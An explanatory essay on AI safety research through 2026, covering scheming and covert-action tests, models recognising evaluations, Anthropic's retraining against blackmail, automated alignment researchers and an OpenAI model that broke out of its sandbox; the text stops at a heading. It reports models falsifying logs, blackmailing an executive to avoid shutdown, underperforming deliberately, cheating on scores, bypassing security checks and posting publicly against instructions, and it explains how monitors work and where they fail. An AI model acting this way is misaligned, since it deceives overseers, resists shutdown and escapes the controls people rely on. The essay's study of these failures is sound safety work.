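Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Because aims are hard to observe, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) counts covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In one test, a model records readings above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it receives an impossible programming task and may claim to have finished it. The researchers found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in models from Google and Anthropic.

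A model punished for deception may only learn to hide it better. The researchers tried to prevent this with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. Under these rules, the model must not act covertly, must report any breach, and must refuse a task and explain the problem if it can't comply. The trained models quoted the rules when reasoning about new tasks, which suggests they had learned more than the right answers to the training examples.

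The tests were 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built using different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These are good results for a repair on held-out tests, although OpenAI described the remaining failures as rare but serious.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has an internal test for everyday deception, such as claiming to have improved a user's code without doing so. Training reduced the rate of deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, a fall of 55%. The test measures a different behaviour in a different way, so the two results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but suggests that the models may have recognised the other tests more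 easily.

### How much recognition could explain

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to find out whether recognising a test affected their behaviour. The models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added it. OpenAI therefore accepts that recognition may explain part of the improvement, but its account gives no figure for that part.

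Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test. Before training, o3 acted covertly in 13% of tests, so its rate in the tests it did not recognise must have been at least 13%. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests.

A smaller rise in test recognition would explain much less of the improvement. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that some of the alignment training had at least doubled evaluation awareness. If o3 went from recognising 20% of tests to recognising 40%, and never acted covertly in a test it recognised, its rate of covert behaviour would fall from 13% to 9.75%. That drop is about a quarter of the actual improvement, and the rest would be a real change in behaviour.

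However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues later ran the same collection of tests on GPT-5.2, which mentioned being in an alignment test in its reasoning in 27% of runs. When the researchers gave about 10,000 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, it classified 99.99% as tests. Answering a direct question is easier than noticing a test unprompted, and o3 is an older model. Still, the result makes it plausible that o3 recognised the tests more than 97% of the time, so the calculation doesn't rule out that recognition explains most of the improvement.

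Models also learn to think about tests without any training against deception. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of o3's training that rewarded success on difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The researchers also measured metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model.

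The safety training that followed had mixed effects. In the log test, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or to leave its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still trying to distinguish between these explanations. In another test, the model learned that a high score would stop its developers from releasing it, which gave it a reason to answer badly. In that test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer that looked only at the log test would have missed this regression.

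### Suppressing a model's signs of recognition

Editing written reasoning can't remove a thought that the model never wrote down. Anthropic therefore altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an experiment described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The researchers first looked for patterns of activity associated with tests. For example, they compared the model's activity on a statement that it was being tested with its activity on a statement that it was talking to a user. They then suppressed these patterns while the model worked through scenarios where it could misbehave.

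| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Normal misconduct | Misconduct with recognition suppressed | Misconduct by the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a tempting opportunity | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

In one of the tempting scenarios, a company was about to run a scan that could expose the model's misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With one of the patterns suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so, and that recognising it had affected its decision to refuse.

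The 8% to 9% figure comes from the pattern with the largest effect, and most of the others produced between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random patterns caused no misconduct, so general disruption of the model probably doesn't explain the result. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the test-related patterns also carried information about good behaviour.

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 normally did even when its recognition of tests was suppressed, so recognition did not explain all of the improvement. An earlier version from Sonnet 4.5's training was more sensitive to this suppression, and in some cases it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo, which tested the model separately, said it could not rule out that awareness of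 being tested partly explained the low rates of deception it found.

Anthropic also notes that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Noticing the test might remind it of its ethical principles. This is still a problem for the developer, because a real task may not provide the same reminder.

Anthropic has found small effects in later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse but had little effect on other tests, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test. If so, it would do the same in real conversations, and suppression would make it look worse than it is in real use. Mowshowitz commented that this should not be very hard to test.

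A small effect could also mean the suppression was incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that the intervention reduced what Opus 4.6 said about tests but had less effect on its unspoken awareness of them. A developer can't safely assume that a result for one model applies to its successor, since even two versions of Sonnet 4.5 responded differently.

### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Evaluation awareness has already made some fixed tests less useful. Anthropic used to report results from scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic explains, in the passage Willison quotes, that the collection contained many similar variants of only three scenarios. Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other variants as tests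 too, even when the model did not say so, and no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour.

Several newer Claude models mention tests more often than their predecessors. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports an increase over Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, although one of Anthropic's automated tests suggested the opposite. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more than prior models did. The card added that Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, based on its internal activity, but that this awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

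Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it considers the possibility without saying so. In about 29% of audit transcripts, Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that it was considering whether it was being tested, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 (2026) likewise describes that model's awareness of being tested as significant and not always expressed.

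Written reasoning may also become less reliable evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests that instruct the model to evade its monitors, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. But if a model learns to omit incriminating information, it could mention tests less often either because it recognises fewer of them or because it stops writing down that it has recognised them.

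Repairing models after incidents could make the problem worse. Developers often work on a model until it scores well on tests derived from incidents. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this process doesn't catch a model that misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is monitoring it. Over several rounds of repair, developers could unintentionally favour models that behave well only when they expect supervision.

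### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI researchers described such tests in December 2025 in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues published a larger study of the approach, which they call deployment simulation. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

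The researchers choose recent conversations with an existing model at random and have the new model continue them from their openings. An automated audit searches the new model's replies for new kinds of misconduct. Another model counts the known kinds, and the researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts for the release. After release, they count misconduct in real conversations the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

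GPT-5.2 could rarely tell that a simulated conversation was a test. When the researchers asked a separate copy of the model, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model often recognised those by their exam-style questions or requests for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

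A simulation also doesn't require the developer to guess where a failure will appear. OpenAI had discovered that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this behaviour before release. The fault was fairly common, however, so this one success provides little evidence of how well an audit would find rarer ones.

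### Forecasts and real failure rates

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They revised the forecasts in April after making the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 behaviours they tracked.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
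|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 across the releases studied. The researchers also compared the simulations with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which come from conversations that had previously caused failures. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

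The simulation compared less favourably with a simpler method, which assumed that each failure rate in GPT-5.4 would stay the same as in GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Where rates changed substantially, it gave the closer forecast in eight of 11 cases. This matters after a repair, because the developer needs to know whether the failure rate has changed.

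The method's forecasts can be badly wrong. The rate of calculator hacking was forecast to fall by more than 80%, but it tripled. A developer relying on that forecast after trying to repair the fault would have concluded that it was almost gone.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with its behaviour in real use. The largest errors remained, so they probably came from differences between the simulated and real systems. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

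Before returning a repaired model to service, a developer could make a similar check by running the faulty version on its own recorded conversations and seeing whether the failure appears about as often as it did in real use. If the simulation doesn't reproduce the original failure, a clean result for the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked.

The comparison also depends on the model that counts failures. If it misses half of them both in the simulation and in service, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. It identifies deceptive behaviour partly from the written reasoning of the model being assessed, so its counts would become less reliable if models learned to conceal their intentions.

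### New uses, tools and rare events

Because the recordings come from the past, they miss what people ask after a major news event or once they have a new tool or a more capable model. The ChatGPT sample also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and applications that connect to the model through OpenAI's programming interface. If the online shop's assistant used that interface, the sample would not have included its conversations. Failure rates often varied more during a single release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI sometimes adjusted the system's instructions during that time.

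The recorded users also can't react to the new model, which normally writes only one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That result concerns average failure rates in ordinary chats and may not apply when users are trying to provoke a failure.

Tools are harder to simulate because a model can use them to change things outside the conversation. An assistant with access to a shop's accounts might issue a real refund during a test. If the developer blocks the refund, the model may receive an error message that it would not see in real use, and behave differently afterwards. Even reading a file can be hard to reproduce, because someone may have changed or deleted the file since the original conversation.

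To deal with this, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested the method on about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. Another model tried to distinguish the simulated work from the real work. The simulation passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judging model were guessing.

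OpenAI has since used simulated programming tasks to compare newer models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. These comparisons cover actions that a short question would never prompt. But the original conversation helps the imitator less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one. If the new model tries a command that nobody has used before, the imitator may have to guess its effect, and a dangerous side effect could go unnoticed.

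Outside researchers generally have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. An outside tester could use such data to check a developer's general claims, but could hardly use it to confirm that a particular repair had worked.

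Rare failures remain the hardest to find. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that handles 10 million requests a day could therefore fail up to 50 times a day without the simulation giving a useful estimate. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

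Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does. This wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use that ability.

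## Anthropic's retraining against blackmail and other misconduct

Recorded conversations contain few moments when a model could do something drastic, so developers also have to test models in invented scenarios. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model working with tools takes harmful action against the people it works for. In the best-known test, a model handles email for a fictional organisation and is instructed to serve American interests. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair.

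Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models from several developers chose blackmail in some runs, and that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The models often reasoned that they could no longer pursue their goal once they were gone. The longer account of the repair, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the behavior mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, where an AI facing shutdown is often a character in a dramatic story.

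One of their experiments supports this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seemed to have made good behaviour depend partly on the name. Businesses often rename the models they use, so developers should repeat their tests under other names.

### Training near the test and far from it

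Anthropic began by training on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is competing with another system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The average misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

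They then changed the answers by giving the model that generated them extra instructions to think about honesty, social rules and people's right to make the final decision. They removed these instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the answers. The model in these examples still resisted the temptation, but it more often explained why. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

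In the third training set, a user with an ethical problem asks for advice, and the AI itself faces no temptation. In one example, a security specialist at an electricity network wants to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks are moving faster than his staff. Claude declines to choose a limit for him, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only actions that are easy to reverse. Training on this "difficult advice" also reduced misconduct to about 1%, using about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of scenarios resembling the test.

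The held-out assessment in the table is an automated check for a much wider range of misconduct. Amounts are in tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

| Training added to Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misconduct on the original tests | Held-out assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% | Starting point |
| Scenarios close to the test, good actions only | 30 million | 15% | Not given separately |
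| Scenarios close to the test, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% | No improvement |
| More scenarios with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% | No improvement |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | About 1% | Lowest overall misconduct |

Training on material similar to the original tests removed about 95% of the misconduct on those tests but did not reduce misconduct on the held-out assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

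Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Of these, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios close to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had the newer training. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the cause.

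Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A developer could therefore choose a sensible kind of training data, such as material unlike the test, and still get little benefit if the answers were mediocre.

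Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result isn't directly comparable with those in the table because the starting model was different and the figure covers only blackmail.

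A model might simply memorise the constitution, so the researchers compared its recall of the text with its behaviour. Models that recalled the text better also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. This gap remained in Opus 4.5, which suggests that even successful retraining did not fully connect the model to the character it had learned about.

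The improvement from these methods also persisted through further training. Anthropic trained three of four versions of a small model on the constitution, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. The versions that began with better behaviour still behaved better afterwards. This matters because developers usually continue training a model after fixing a fault.

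### Automated researchers and ten other failures

Finding the advice data took many rounds of trial and error. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had Claude Opus 4.8 do this kind of work. For each of ten failures, five copies of Claude read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

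The automated researchers knew the names of three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. They received scores but never saw the questions. Another benchmark was kept completely hidden, in files that only a separate scoring program could read.

| Failure | Behaviour the researchers wanted to reduce | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | False premises and repeated pressure from the user |
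| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick | A new family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
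| Social bias | Letting someone's group determine what the model writes | Scenes about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Pursuing a score instead of what the user wants | Games that set rewards against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

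The score for each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps would score 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. This discouraged methods that worked on only one version of a failure.

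Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen ones separately with Petri. In this tool, one model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved these ratings for almost every failure and conversation length, including on larger models.

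The improvement varied widely by failure. For prompt injection, the average Petri rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, where lower is safer. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, closing roughly 28% of the gap to the best possible rating. The same method had closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks used to develop it. The two figures measure different things, because Petri puts the model under more pressure and scores its worst moment, but a developer who reported only the benchmarks would have made this repair look very successful.

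The researchers also tried using just one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved a different benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the other tests.

These repairs were narrow even though the automated researchers had not seen any test questions, because the scores alone could guide the search towards whatever was peculiar to one test. The original method had worked better because it had to improve scores on several different tests at once.

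#### Checking what the repairs damaged

Retraining can reduce misconduct by making a model less useful. The automated researchers' retrained models therefore also had to pass tests of academic knowledge (300 questions), mathematics (200 problems) and instruction-following (200 tasks). The scoring program rejected a method only if, on at least one test, the 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's score lay entirely below the original model's interval.

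This check allowed substantial regressions. Instruction-following got worse in all ten of the winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. With only 200 tasks, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. One winning method also lost ten points in mathematics. Any one of these drops might have been chance, but the decline across all ten methods suggests that the training usually did make models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

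A model could also easily improve its safety score by refusing more requests. So in a week-long search on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the researchers added a check for excessive refusal while trying to reduce ten kinds of misconduct together. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

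#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

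Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the participants could not test and revise their ideas, while an automated team made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure and learned from the results. The team's best score also includes some luck because it is the highest of many noisy results. Researchers at the leading AI companies might have had better resources and stronger incentives than the participants.

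The difference between Anthropic's average results is especially large for deception. Its automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic describes the best automated method as only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used the same central idea, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

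The automated search cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Starting from a human idea didn't improve its results. The study is therefore good evidence that automated researchers can quickly search for repairs to failures that people have already defined and can measure. It provides less evidence about whether they can judge which failures to measure.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to be cautious about extending this approach. It warns that automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, because training and selection leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of similar models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are right. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using benchmarks to judge whether a method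 works, but their experiments with a single benchmark show that this protects a developer only if the benchmarks cover the failure well.

Some of the automated researchers also cheated. A monitor confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, and about two-thirds of these were retests of the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods chosen for the main results came from a confirmed attempt. A developer's staff could unintentionally inflate a repair's score in the same way by repeating a test until the model passes.

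In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it made more than 50 attempts, the best of which closed 65% of the gap on a Petri assessment of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had used the Petri scores to guide its search, so the 65% is not a held-out result. The study also didn't test whether any of the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

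### What a perfect blackmail score means now

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and often recognised them as tests, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave if it believed a threat was real.

Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the blackmail emails activated internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content and with AI safety. These patterns had grown stronger during training. A model may therefore avoid blackmail partly because the emails look contrived.

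Starting with Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training models on scenarios close to the test, which makes a perfect score more informative. However, the researchers still used the test to compare possible training sets, and because the original scenario is public, later models may have been trained on text about it.

Researchers call it contamination when test material gets into a model's training data. This can happen without anyone adding the test deliberately, because developers collect training text from the internet, where people have quoted the emails, described the correct response and argued about why models failed. Removing exact copies would leave the news reports, translations and retellings. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using models whose original training came before Anthropic published the scenario. They could not offer the same assurance for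 every future Anthropic model.

Contamination could improve a score in two ways. A model might learn that Kyle's emails call for a refusal to blackmail, without learning to behave well in other conflicts. Or it might recognise the scenario as a well-known test and take more care than usual. In either case, its score would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a new situation. Contamination could also lower the score. If models fall back on stories about AI when their safety training doesn't cover a situation, thousands of articles about Claude blackmailing an executive could reinforce the idea that an AI in that position resorts to blackmail.

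A developer can check for this by writing new scenarios that keep the conflict but change the details. For example, an assistant at a hospital might discover that the manager replacing it has lied about a qualification. If the model behaves well in Kyle's case but badly at the hospital, the retraining worked less well than the famous test suggests. The developer should keep some of these scenarios private and replace them after repeated use. The scenarios would also need to be realistic.

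*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that later Claude models, among others, still took unauthorised actions in some newly written scenarios. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results don't show how often models would misbehave in ordinary use.

Even without contamination, the old test covers very few situations. If a model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, Anthropic's three scenarios count as only three tests. If a model passed all three, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would still be 63%, and that assumes the scenarios were a random sample of real conflicts, which they weren't. The blackmail test is now most useful for catching regressions. A failure would give Anthropic a clear reason to investigate a new model, but a pass should do little to increase confidence in it.

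Anthropic has other, stronger reasons for confidence. Training on advice and on the constitution improved behaviour in tests that looked very different from the training data, and the improvement lasted through later training. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and has also seen other kinds of misconduct decrease. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 judges that contamination and Goodhart's law pose little significant risk to its wider assessment of the model's alignment. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

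Kutasov and colleagues don't present the perfect score as a guarantee. Their experiments mainly used small and medium-sized models, and they can't fully explain why some of the methods work. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. Anthropic accepts that its assessments cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

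## OpenAI's long-running model, paused and restored in 2026

OpenAI discovered the failures of one of its models while its own staff were using it, whereas Anthropic found the blackmail problem in scenarios it had invented. OpenAI withdrew the model, retrained it, built new safeguards and restored limited access, then described the process in a post on 20 July 2026. The post is probably the fullest account any developer has published of withdrawing and restoring a model, although it contains almost no figures. News coverage such as Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) relied on the same post, so nearly everything known about the repair comes from OpenAI.

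OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Solving problems like this requires a model that keeps trying after many failed attempts, but the same persistence caused trouble when the obstacle was a security restriction.

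### Failures during internal use

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but the new model often kept looking for a way out. In one evaluation it took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. It had been told to report the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted there.

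In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

The model needed about an hour to get past the restrictions in the speedrun, so a half-hour test would have missed the failure. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to misbehave. If it has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a 100-hour task. The hourly chance may rise during a run, because OpenAI found that a model can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions.

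OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company had entered in the contest. The consequences were mild, but closing the post would not have undone the leak of a password or customer data either.

### Four changes to the model and its surroundings

OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these and made four changes before restoring it.

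| Change | What it acts on | Evidence that OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Tests derived from the incidents | Neither directly, but the results guide the retraining | Better scores led to safer behaviour in use, without figures |
| Training to remember instructions over long runs | The model | The model stayed aligned for longer, without figures |
| Monitoring of whole sequences of actions | The surroundings | A replay of earlier incidents |
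| More visibility and control for users | The surroundings | None |

OpenAI wanted the new tests to resemble real use in both content and length. It has not published them, but the online shop could build something similar. Its assistant might spend a simulated day processing returns under a spending limit, with a queue of angry customers it could satisfy only by exceeding the limit. A test like this keeps the conflict between the task and the restriction, and gives the model enough time to look for a way around the limit.

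The retraining was partly meant to improve the model's memory of its user's instructions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which can add many hours of commands, results and error messages. Forgetting could explain why the model followed the contest's instructions instead of its user's, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier. In the second incident, the model described the check it was evading, so it had not forgotten it. OpenAI also took steps to make the model less inclined to act without permission, but memory training is the only example it gives.

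OpenAI changed its monitoring because many existing safeguards checked each action separately. If the shop's assistant changes a delivery address, marks a parcel as lost and sends a replacement, staff might approve each step, but together the steps could send a free coat to a stranger. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole session as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a security limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue.

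Leaving this decision to the user works poorly if most alerts are false. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a real violation, and the monitor flags 95% of those sessions and 2% of the harmless ones. Only about one alert in 22 would be real. A user who has dismissed twenty false alarms and wants the task finished may dismiss the next one without reading it. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Fewer interruptions should encourage users to take alerts seriously, but OpenAI would need to repeat its tests after each adjustment to check that the monitor still catches as many violations.

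OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more extensive monitoring system, introduced that summer for training runs and evaluations in which the company's more capable models use tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

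Such a monitor might have prevented the GitHub post, because the model spent an hour on attempts that a reader of the whole session could have noticed. But an alert after 30 minutes and then 30 minutes of checking would have used up that hour. The July monitor would have been more useful here because it can pause a session immediately.

The last change lets users inspect long sessions, including what the model did and when the monitor intervened. This could help them find out what went wrong, although few will read every action in a session that lasts for days.

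None of the four changes repairs the sandbox. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported that OpenAI had addressed the vulnerabilities, but OpenAI did not mention doing so in its post. In August, OpenAI described the stronger isolation it had begun to introduce for its research environments after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

### Replaying the incidents

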